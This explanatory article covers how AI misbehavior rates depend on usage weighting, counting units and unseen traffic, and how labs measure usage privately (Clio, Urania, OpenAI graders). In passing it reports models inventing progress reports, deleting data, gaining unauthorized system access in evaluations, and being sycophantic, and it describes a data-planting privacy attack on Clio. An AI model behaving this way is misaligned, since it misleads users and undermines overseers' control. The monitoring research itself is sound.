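# Using real usage data to weight estimates of how often AI models misbehave

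## Why a behavior rate depends on the mix of situations

A behavior rate is the share of an AI model's responses, conversations or actions that show a particular behavior, such as inventing a fact, helping someone plan violence, or claiming to have searched the web when it did not. Companies that build large language models estimate these rates before releasing a model and can measure them again afterwards. They publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release.

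A behavior rate is an average over situations, and a model behaves better in some situations than in others. It may almost never go wrong when asked for a recipe but go wrong fairly often in a long exchange with someone in acute distress. The overall rate therefore depends on each situation's share of the average. One answer is to count situations in the proportions in which people actually bring them to the model, which gives a usage-weighted rate. Software engineers worked this way before language models existed. They describe a program's reliability relative to its *operational profile*, a probability distribution over the demands users place on it, because the same program is more or less reliable depending on how people use it. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) includes this point among the fundamentals of the field.

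Here, a *context* is everything available to the model when it acts: the conversation so far, its instructions, and its tools and files. A *context type* is a class of similar contexts, such as relationship advice or unattended coding.

### Capability and propensity

Behavior rates measure propensity, which is how a model tends to behave when it could act in several ways, rather than capability, which is what the model is able to do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine both a model's capabilities and its propensities, such as its tendency to hallucinate, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

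Capabilities and propensities need different kinds of estimate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something when it "tried". Under this definition, a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since the tester may have worded the request badly or withheld a tool the model needed. Testers therefore vary the prompts, add tools, allow more attempts, and report the best performance they get. This approach doesn't work for propensities. If a tester gets a model to deceive a user once in a thousand attempts, this shows that the model can deceive, but almost nothing about how often it will.

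Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add a second difference between capabilities and propensities. A system can have too much or too little of a propensity, but more of a capability does not make it worse at a task. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and a reckless or timid agent will miss it.

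The same researchers criticize the usual practice of reporting a single score for each tendency, because the score shifts with the mix of situations in the benchmark. They propose estimating where a model sits on an underlying scale, say from risk-seeking to risk-averse, and marking each test item with the range of positions that leads to success. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. This is an improvement, though they showed it on mild tendencies (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge) and on deliberately easy multiple-choice questions. The method also gives only a probability of success for each item, so anyone who wants to know how often the model will fail must still decide how many items of each sort to average over.

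### The weighting formula

"How often" has no value until someone fixes a *reference distribution*, the mix of contexts over which to average. Once it is fixed, the calculation is short. Divide the contexts into types. Let $w_k$ be the share of type $k$ in the mix, with the shares adding up to 1, and let $r_k$ be the *conditional rate*, the behavior rate within that type alone. The overall or *marginal* rate is

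$$R = \sum_k w_k \, r_k$$

A reference distribution is a *usage distribution* when its shares come from what people do with a particular product over a particular period. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula in two layers, using success rates instead of failure rates. It combines the rates for subdomains (such as Python and C++) into rates for domains (such as coding and law), then combines those into a figure for the whole model. It also treats the weights as uncertain, since nobody knows exactly how the model will be used in the future.

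The weights can change a model's overall score substantially. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Its weighted average is about 87% if nine in ten questions come from the easier set, and about 59% if nine in ten come from the harder set.

With rare misbehavior the spread is far wider. The following example is invented. Suppose that a model's responses fall into three context types, with these shares and failure rates:

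| Context type | Share of responses | Conditional rate | Failures per 100,000 responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 |
| Coding agents | 4.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 |
| Conversations with people in crisis | 0.1% | 1 in 50 | 2.0 |

Weighting the three types of conversation by usage gives 7.85 failures per 100,000 responses. Weighting them equally gives about 700, and using only the crisis conversations gives 2,000. The largest figure is about 250 times the smallest, even though the model and its failure rate within each type are the same in all three calculations.

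In the table, crisis conversations make up a thousandth of use but about a quarter of the failures, while everyday questions make up nearly all of use but only about an eighth of the failures. The choice of weights affects which fix looks worthwhile. With usage weights, halving the coding agents' failure rate removes about 2.5 failures per 100,000 responses, compared with 1 for halving the crisis rate, so a developer would fix the agents. With equal weights, halving the crisis rate cuts the average from 700 to 367 failures per 100,000 responses, while halving the coding rate barely changes it.

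An old example from reliability engineering shows why a team that counts faults without weighting them by use will spend its time on the wrong ones. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, which found that about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. By Zhao's rough arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2.

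The argument holds as long as failures are about equally serious. A harmful reply to someone who is suicidal is more serious than a botched code edit, and the formula doesn't account for the difference unless the assessor adds a weight for severity.

### Four reference distributions

Developers have four obvious choices for the mix, each suited to a different question: situations that testers write by hand, prompts chosen because models fail on them, equal weights for every category, and actual use.

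Hand-written tests show a developer whether a model misbehaves in the situations the testers thought of. The resulting failure rate applies only to that list of situations. If a model fails 4 of 200 scenarios, its failure rate is 2%, but adding 200 easy scenarios that it passes would halve the rate. Such tests are useful for situations that matter a great deal and seldom arise. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI rates its traditional evaluations, including hand-written ones, as the better tool for rare, severe risks.

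Failure rates on adversarially selected prompts can be even further from the rates in real use. OpenAI keeps sets of "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that previously led its models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on these prompts with rates in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. For violent content, the model GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the challenging prompts, more than 1,000 times its rate in real use of 13.7 per 100,000 responses. The ratio differs between behaviors, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. For extremist content, GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the challenging prompts but on 4.6 per 100,000 responses in real use. The real-use rate had risen from 0.8 for its predecessor, and the challenging prompts did not reveal that increase.

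Adversarial prompts are good for comparing models under pressure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92% of the time and the earlier version 27%. The prompts were hard enough to separate the two versions clearly. But the remaining 8% is not an estimate of the share of distressed users who receive a bad reply, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these sets are "not representative of average production traffic".

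Averaging a model's scores across a benchmark's categories gives each category equal weight, often without this being stated. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object to this plain averaging. It keeps small categories visible, because a failure that affects few people counts as much as one that affects millions, but the result depends on how the categories are divided. If the invented crisis type is split into people in mourning and people considering suicide, with the same failure rate in each, the equal-weighted average rises from 700 to about 1,025, although neither the model nor its users have changed. The usage-weighted rate stays at 7.85 because the type's 0.1% share of usage is split too.

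A developer who wants to know what share of responses will go wrong next month, if people keep using the product as they do now, needs the mix of situations found in actual use. Zhao calls this *acceptance testing*, as opposed to *debug testing*, which looks for failures to fix. Laboratories get the weights by analyzing conversations with tools that report patterns and keep individual exchanges private. OpenAI estimates the failure rates of an unreleased model by using it to regenerate replies in real past conversations, a method it calls Deployment Simulation.

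A rate for "actual use" still needs to specify the product and period it covers. The ChatGPT rates of Williams and colleagues come from conversations that users let OpenAI use to improve its models. They exclude business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from outside software, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions would remove most of the coding agents in the invented example, and coding agents produced more than half of its failures.

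Opinions differ most about severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behavior, and that understanding a system's risk requires studying real deployments and how different users interact with it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, the tail is what matters and the average does not summarize it. These positions are compatible, because a usage-weighted rate can accurately forecast ordinary failures and still be a poor guide to whether a model will do something catastrophic even once.

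### What counts as one

Even for a fixed mix of situations, the rate depends on the unit used to count failures. The ChatGPT rates above are per 100,000 assistant turns (replies). Other units that Zhao lists for language models include tasks, conversations, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and hours of service.

The rates in the invented example change a good deal when they are counted per conversation instead of per response. If an everyday conversation holds 5 responses, a coding session 50, and a crisis conversation 20, then 100,000 responses make up 19,000 everyday conversations, 98 coding sessions and 5 crisis conversations. If every failure falls in a different conversation, the overall rate is about 41 per 100,000 conversations, compared with 7.85 per 100,000 responses. The crisis type makes up 0.1% of responses but under 0.03% of conversations, and its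 conditional rate rises from 1 in 50 responses to 2 in 5 conversations. Failures may also cluster, since a model that makes a mistake in one reply may well carry it into the next. If failures came in pairs, the overall rate per conversation would be half as high.

The unit affects the weights as well as the rates, as OpenAI's published figures show. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are shares of contexts and don't measure how the model replied. Using the 0.07% as a weight for a failure rate per message would overstate the contribution of conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania sevenfold. A share of users also needs a time window, because more people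 will have at least one such conversation over a year than over a week.

An agent's misbehavior rate can be measured per action or per run. Williams and colleagues note that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files, edit code or contact other services. If an agent takes 300 actions per run and deletes something it should not have in one run out of a hundred, its rate is 1% per run but 1 in 30,000 per action. A second agent that did the same damage but split its work into 600 smaller actions per run would have half the rate per action.

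Another choice is whether to count bad responses or bad prompts. A failure rate of 1 in 50 in crisis conversations could mean that every prompt has a 2% chance of a bad reply, or that one prompt in fifty gets a bad reply every time. A person who gets a bad reply and sends the same prompt again will almost certainly get a good one in the first case, but will get another bad one in the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish these cases by sampling many replies to each prompt and recording what fraction show the behavior. Among other measures, they report the share of prompts for which that fraction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one half, that share is zero in the first case and 2% in the second.

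The chance of seeing at least one failure grows with the number of prompts, even when the rate per response stays fixed. At the invented rate of 7.85 failures per 100,000 responses, a tester who draws 1,000 responses from ordinary use has about a 92% chance of seeing no failures. Among 100,000 responses, at least one failure is almost certain.

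## How laboratories measure what people use AI for

A usage-weighted rate needs the share of each context type in real use, the $w_k$ of the weighting formula. The evidence for those shares is in conversations that people expect to stay private. People also send millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deals with both problems by having a model read the conversations and showing analysts only groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, and researchers who build or attack similar tools have since used it as their point of comparison.

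### How Clio works

Analysts begin a run by sampling conversations, and their sampling method affects the weights. They can pick conversations at random, so that each counts once, or pick model responses at random and keep the conversations they came from, which favors long conversations. In the previous section's invented example, coding sessions make up about 0.5% of conversations but 4.9% of responses, so the choice of method would change their weight almost tenfold. Anthropic picked conversations at random for its published list of common uses, which covers one million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai in October 2024.

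A small, cheap model then reads each conversation and answers set questions about it. Anthropic calls the answers *facets*. Ordinary code fills in some facets, such as the number of turns, and the model supplies others, such as the language, the task, or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. For open-ended questions, the model is prompted to write at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For example, if someone pastes in a letter from a named landlord in Leeds and asks how to get a deposit back, the facet for the request might read "the user asked for help recovering a rental deposit".

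Next, Clio groups the conversations. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, an *embedding*, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters. It picks $k$ center points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The deposit request would probably end up with other tenancy disputes. The number of clusters grows with the sample and can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values of $k$ secret because they would help abusers work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without forming a visible cluster.

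Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few distinct accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model receives 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbors. In a separate call, the model rates this text for privacy. A score of 1 means that the text could identify a person, 3 means that it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 means that it contains nothing specific. Clio removes clusters that score too low.

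Finally, the model arranges the clusters under broader headings, level by level. Analysts can browse the cluster names as a map or a tree, without seeing the conversations, and check each cluster's size and how it divides by another facet, such as language. In the October 2024 sample, the largest heading was web and mobile application development, with over 10% of conversations. Anthropic estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

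Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened its output to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

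A tally like that is more useful for weighting failure rates than a list of topics. Clio usually clusters short summaries of what the user wanted, not full contexts with their instructions, tools and files. A request to fix a bug can produce the same summary whether the model is giving advice in a chat window or editing files unattended, though the risks are very different. Analysts can distinguish these cases by asking directly about tools or supervision, but they have to think of the question first.

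### How accurate the shares are

Anthropic's reviewers compared 200 conversations with Clio's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors were usually in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests, generally the less harmful ones. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

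To test the whole process at once, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

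An accuracy of 94% is enough for large categories but may not be for small ones, because a few misclassified conversations from a large category can outnumber the conversations that belong in a small one. Suppose the 6% of errors scatter evenly over the other 19 subjects. A subject with a true share of 20% would then appear to have 19%. A subject with a true share of 0.1% would appear to have about 0.4%, and its contribution to a weighted failure rate would be about four times what it should be. Real errors fall mostly between similar subjects, so a rare type is most likely to be miscounted when it resembles a common one, as conversations with people in crisis resemble ordinary requests for relationship advice. The 94% figure is weak evidence of accuracy on rare types, because the subjects in the test averaged nearly a thousand conversations each.

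The wording of the questions can also distort the shares. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude what went wrong in a conversation without allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The resulting clusters overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong. The prompts for naming clusters add to this bias because they slightly favor names that clearly describe harm.

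Nobody reads the underlying conversations in these studies, so such errors are hard to catch. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading clusters. The outside groups had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Weights taken from Clio are therefore a model's interpretation of the conversations, and their error is largest where the weight is smallest.

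### How well Clio protects privacy

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained after each stage in a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a specific group. After summarization, the figure was about 1.5%. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions scored 5 for privacy, and the rest scored 4.

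An automated auditor produced those scores, using the same kind of check that Clio uses to filter its output. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained planted fictional private details. But any kind of leak that the auditor cannot recognize would both pass the filter and go uncounted in the measurement.

In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the clusters from the three outside studies, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software.

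Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a stronger adversary who can add conversations to the sample that Clio analyzes. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not the live system, and their targets were synthetic medical chats mixed with real public ones. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and when the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats when the sample was larger.

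Anthropic had considered such an attack and judged it possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study ends, so the attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send conversations in bulk. Neither side has tested the attack on the live system. But the experiment shows that Clio's layers of redaction and checking can fail together once hostile conversations are in the sample, so much of the protection depends on keeping them out.

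### Usage analysis with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy replaces this reliance on a model's judgment with a limit that holds whatever the attacker knows. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

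Under differential privacy, whatever an analyst publishes would have been almost as likely if any given person had never used the product. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a tighter limit on the difference, and $\delta$ allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails. To meet the definition, a procedure adds random noise to its counts. Tamkin and colleagues considered such formal guarantees but decided they were hard to apply to the rich written descriptions that Clio produces.

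*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that protects users' privacy by building its descriptions of conversations from keywords. A model extracts keywords and a short summary from each conversation. A differentially private algorithm groups the conversations, and another uses noisy counts to pick out keywords that are common within each group. The system describes each group using only those keywords, so a detail that only one person mentioned has almost no chance of appearing in the description, even if the first model failed to remove it.

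*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study, describes using Urania to analyze what people ask image generators for. It reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a comparable system without its privacy guarantee, and that an attack meant to reveal whether a given person's data was in the sample found little leakage. Both results come from Google, which built Urania.

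The noise hardly affects the weights of common uses. In a textbook version with $\varepsilon = 1$, where each person adds one conversation to one category, the noise on a count is typically one or two conversations, which is negligible in a category of 10,000. Rare uses may be left out entirely. The appearance of a category could reveal that somebody belongs to it, so the procedure publishes a category only if its noisy count passes a threshold. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, the textbook threshold is about 14. Real systems divide their privacy budget among several steps and must allow for people who hold many conversations, so their thresholds are higher.

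*SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods, reports that existing methods for discovering categories mostly handle one attribute at a time, which loses further detail. If such a method shows that 5% of conversations are about medicine and that the user is in distress in 2%, the share in which a distressed user asks about medicine could be anything from zero to 2%. That combination may be the context type that matters.

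### Letting graders read the conversations

OpenAI's route to a usage-weighted rate skips the shares altogether. Williams and colleagues drew about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Software removed account identifiers and identifiable information before the analysis. For each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, a *grader*, a model instructed to label responses, then judged whether the final reply showed it. If $y_i$ is 1 when reply $i$ shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate over $n$ replies is

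$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\hat r_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of sampled replies of type $k$ and $\hat r_k$ is the failure rate among them. The second expression is the weighting formula again. Because OpenAI samples turns uniformly, each type gets its proper weight without anyone having to define the types or estimate their shares. No minimum group size applies either, so a type that makes up 0.1% of responses contributes about 100 replies to a sample of 100,000.

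The method measures only behaviors for which somebody has written a grader, although OpenAI also runs an automated search for new behaviors. A grader's false alarms can distort low rates. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the measured rate doubles. The raw text stays with the company, which publishes only rates and statistical comparisons, so outsiders have no descriptions from which to extract someone's details. Users must still trust the removal of identifiers and the company's internal controls.

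*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another OpenAI method. Unlike Clio, it groups failures instead of topics. Models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, check whether ChatGPT caused this, and cluster any faults they find. The faults included invented progress reports on work that ChatGPT could not do and a spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data.

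Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. Searching these conversations is therefore an efficient way to find unexpected faults, but it cannot by itself show how often faults occur overall, because it deliberately samples conversations where they are more common. It also tends to miss failures that leave the user satisfied, such as a confident wrong answer that the user believes.

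### What a minimum group size removes

The minimum group size protects users' privacy. If three people in a sample asked about the same rare illness, a relative might recognize one of them from the description of their cluster. But the rule also removes clusters that are small because the situation is unusual, and some of the worst failures may occur in unusual situations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

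In the invented example, about 5 in every 19,000 conversations were crisis conversations, so a sample of 250,000, the size the outside groups used, would contain about 65 of them. A minimum cluster size of 50 conversations, which Annamalai and colleagues give as an example, would keep this cluster, but a minimum of 100 would remove it. A minimum of 50 would also remove it if k-means happened to split it evenly between people in mourning and people considering suicide, since each half would have about 33 conversations. An analyst who used only the remaining clusters would then estimate the overall failure rate at about 5.9 per 100,000 responses instead of 7.85.

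Merging small clusters into larger neighbors is less harmful than deleting them. If the analyst merges crisis conversations with everyday ones and measures failures across the merged group, the overall rate stays at 7.85. But the merged group's rate is about 3 per 100,000, and no one could tell from that figure that one reply in 50 goes wrong in crisis conversations.

A bigger sample also helps. A million conversations would contain about 260 of the crisis type, enough to pass a minimum of 100, and the run would cost about $500 at Anthropic's 2024 prices. After the Imperial College audit, however, Anthropic announced that it would raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially", so that only an extremely widely used tool could show up in a description. This strengthens privacy, but unless samples grow to match, the published shares will become less informative about rare situations.

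A company that already knows which rare situation it is looking for can count cases directly, as OpenAI did with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Only a tiny share of users showed these signs, but ChatGPT has so many users that publishing the figure doesn't identify anyone.

Anthropic uses a separate version of Clio for safety work. This version drops the minimum group sizes and the privacy check on clusters, and its results can be traced to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff may see them, whereas employees get no access to raw conversations in research runs, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Anthropic has used the safety version to find, for example, a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. The company can therefore study rare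 and dangerous uses that may be missing from the usage shares available to outsiders.

Anthropic's staff also reviewed the open-ended clusters in the three outside studies and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of them. These clusters accounted for between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations. The withheld material included descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards.

### What the record leaves out

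Many conversations never enter the sample. The previous section named some kinds of use missing from the ChatGPT rates of Williams and colleagues. The table below lists them all, with a conjecture about why each might differ from the rest.

| Left out of OpenAI's sample | Why it might differ |
|---|---|
| Temporary Chats | People may choose this setting for subjects they want no record of |
| Employee traffic | Staff may test the model's limits more than customers do |
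| ChatGPT Enterprise | Confidential documents and workplace decisions |
| API traffic (software that calls the model directly) | Other companies' products, with their own instructions to the model |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding product | Long runs in which the model edits files and executes commands |
| Conversations with attached files | Long documents, and text in them that the user has not checked |
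| Users who opted out of data use | Possibly more cautious people, or more sensitive material |

OpenAI left out attachments because its software could not yet process them, and most of the other exclusions reflect privacy choices or contracts. Williams and colleagues so say their rates are most representative of the traffic left after filtering. Anthropic's published results similarly leave out Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, covered only consumer-plan users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

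The business gap may be hard to close. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the activity logs used to detect misuse stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated systems still scan the traffic, but alerts go to the customer and no Anthropic employee reads them. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. If such customers adopt it, usage studies will be least likely to include some of the most consequential uses of Claude.

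Consumer chat data would also miss what models do in a developer's own evaluations and training runs, where serious incidents have happened. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* relays Anthropic's account that three Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations the company reported in July 2026.

### Putting limits on the unseen part

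A developer who cannot see part of the traffic can still work out how far it might move the overall rate. Let $u$ be the unseen share of use, $r$ the failure rate in the part that the developer can see, and $r_{\max}$ the highest failure rate that the unseen part could plausibly have. The unseen part contributes at least nothing and at most $u\,r_{\max}$, so the overall rate $R$ satisfies

$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u\,r_{\max}$$

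In the invented example, suppose the developer cannot see the coding agents, which produce 4.9% of responses. The failure rate in the visible traffic is 3.1 per 100,000. If the developer is confident that coding agents fail no more than once in 500 responses, the overall rate lies between about 2.95 and 12.75 per 100,000. The true rate, 7.85, is within that range and about two and a half times the visible rate. Without any limit on the agents' failure rate, the upper end would be about 4,900 per 100,000, which is too high to be useful.

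The width of the range is $u\,r_{\max}$, regardless of the visible rate. The next table shows the overall range under different assumptions, with a visible rate of 10 per 100,000.

| Unseen share of responses | Unseen part fails at most 100 times per 100,000 | Unseen part fails at most 1,000 times per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 to 14.5 | 9.5 to 59.5 |
| 20% | 8 to 28 | 8 to 208 |
| 50% | 5 to 55 | 5 to 505 |

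Collecting more visible conversations makes $r$ more precise but doesn't narrow these ranges. Narrowing them requires seeing a larger share of the traffic or learning more about how the model behaves in the hidden part.

A developer can usually find $u$ by counting requests, which doesn't require reading them. An outsider has to rely on what the company discloses. The count must use the same unit as the failure rate. In the example, a developer who combined the coding agents' share of conversations with a failure rate per response would make the range almost ten times too narrow.

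Choosing $r_{\max}$ is harder and involves judgment. The highest rate in any visible context type is a natural starting point, but the unseen part may include very different situations, such as agents with access to live systems when the visible data is all chats. It helps to split the unseen use into parts and set a separate limit for each. Suppose that the 20% in the table consists of 15% business chat, which probably fails no more than twice as often as consumer chat, and 5% coding agents, which might fail 1,000 times per 100,000. The upper end falls from 208 to 61, and the agents account for 50 of that 61, so the developer knows to examine them next.

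Unseen use also weakens comparisons between models. Suppose a new model cuts the visible failure rate from 10 to 8 per 100,000, 5% of use is unseen, and the failure rate in unseen use is at most 100 per 100,000. The overall rate is then between 9.5 and 14.5 for the old model and between 7.6 and 12.6 for the new one. These ranges overlap, so the overall rate could have risen even though the visible rate fell by a fifth. To rule that out, the developer has to measure failures in unseen use, as OpenAI began to do when it studied about 120,000 coding runs by its own employees.

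## Rates within one kind of use and rates across all use

A developer that can see most of its traffic can break an overall behavior rate into parts and find out which kinds of use produce the failures. In the weighting formula, type $k$ contributes its share of use times its conditional rate, $w_k\, r_k$, to the marginal rate $R$. Its share of all failures is therefore

$$s_k = \frac{w_k\, r_k}{R}$$

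The conditional rate $r_k$ is easy to confuse with $s_k$, the share of all failures that come from type $k$. In the invented example, crisis conversations have a conditional rate of 2% but account for about 25% of failures. Dividing both sides of $s_k = w_k r_k / R$ by $w_k$ gives $s_k / w_k = r_k / R$, so if a type fails at three times the average rate, its share of failures is three times its share of use.

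### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) includes enough figures for a real worked example. It measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them when it should be frank. For example, a sycophantic model might tell someone that their partner is in the wrong after hearing only one side of the story.

Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier picked out 37,657 conversations in which people asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Anthropic sorted these into nine domains by their most prominent topic. An automated grader judged whether Claude pushed back when it should, held its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It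 found sycophancy in 9% of all the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations. Anthropic's post doesn't give a share for spirituality, but *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (ThePrint, 2026), a news report on the study, puts it below 5% and at a third of the traffic for relationships, which implies about 4%. The rest of the table follows by arithmetic.

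| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Sycophancy rate | Sycophantic conversations | Share of all sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | about 1,130 | 33% |
| Spirituality | about 4% | 38% | about 570 | 17% |
| Everything else | about 84% | about 5% | about 1,690 | 50% |
| All guidance | 100% | 9% | about 3,390 | 100% |

Relationships therefore account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations, or 30% to 37% allowing for rounding in the published figures. Spirituality accounts for about a sixth, or a fifth if it makes up as much as 5% of all conversations. Together, the two domains account for about half of the sycophantic conversations but only 16% of all conversations. The average sycophancy rate of 9% is nearly twice the rate in the other domains and less than half the rate in either of these two.

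Grading errors probably make the contrast look weaker than it is. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations in every domain, those errors would account for about 600 of the 1,690 cases under "everything else" but only about 70 of the 1,130 cases about relationships.

The 9% sycophancy rate is a marginal rate over personal guidance conversations, but a conditional rate relative to all Claude.ai use, since guidance is only about 6% of the filtered conversations. Sycophantic guidance is therefore about 0.5% of all filtered conversations. This is a lower limit on the overall sycophancy rate because the study did not grade the other 94%, which may include requests for opinions on essays or business plans.

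Filtering for unique users also changes what the rate describes, because someone who talks to Claude about a failing marriage every night counts about as much as someone who asks one question about a pension. If heavy users' conversations are more often about relationships, such conversations make up more than 12% of Claude's actual traffic, and the overall sycophancy rate is probably higher too.

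### Why relationship conversations go wrong more often

Anthropic points to pushback as a factor in Claude's sycophancy in relationship conversations. People challenged Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

The rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it don't match the overall rate of 9%. Pushback occurs in about 16% of conversations, so the overall rate should be about 10.4%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even the lowest values that round to 18% and 9% would give an overall rate of 9.9%.

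Anthropic's post doesn't explain the mismatch, but ThePrint reports two details that may bear on it. The study also used 100,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and it measured pushback in more than one way. By one measure, 24% of users questioned or rejected Claude's advice, and by another, 15% pushed back on its analysis outright. The 18% and 9% may come from the feedback conversations, in which case they needn't average to a rate measured on a random sample. Using the 24% figure widens the mismatch by raising the expected average to 11.2%. The doubling under pushback is still good evidence that pressure matters, but the two rates shouldn't be used in the weighting formula as if they came from the same sample.

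More frequent pushback also explains very little of the difference between domains. An extra 6 conversations in 100 with pushback, each with a 9-percentage-point higher risk, would raise the rate by about half a point, while the gap between relationships and the average of all other domains is about 18 points. Pushback could explain the gap only if it had a much stronger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, and Anthropic hasn't published the rates that would show whether it does.

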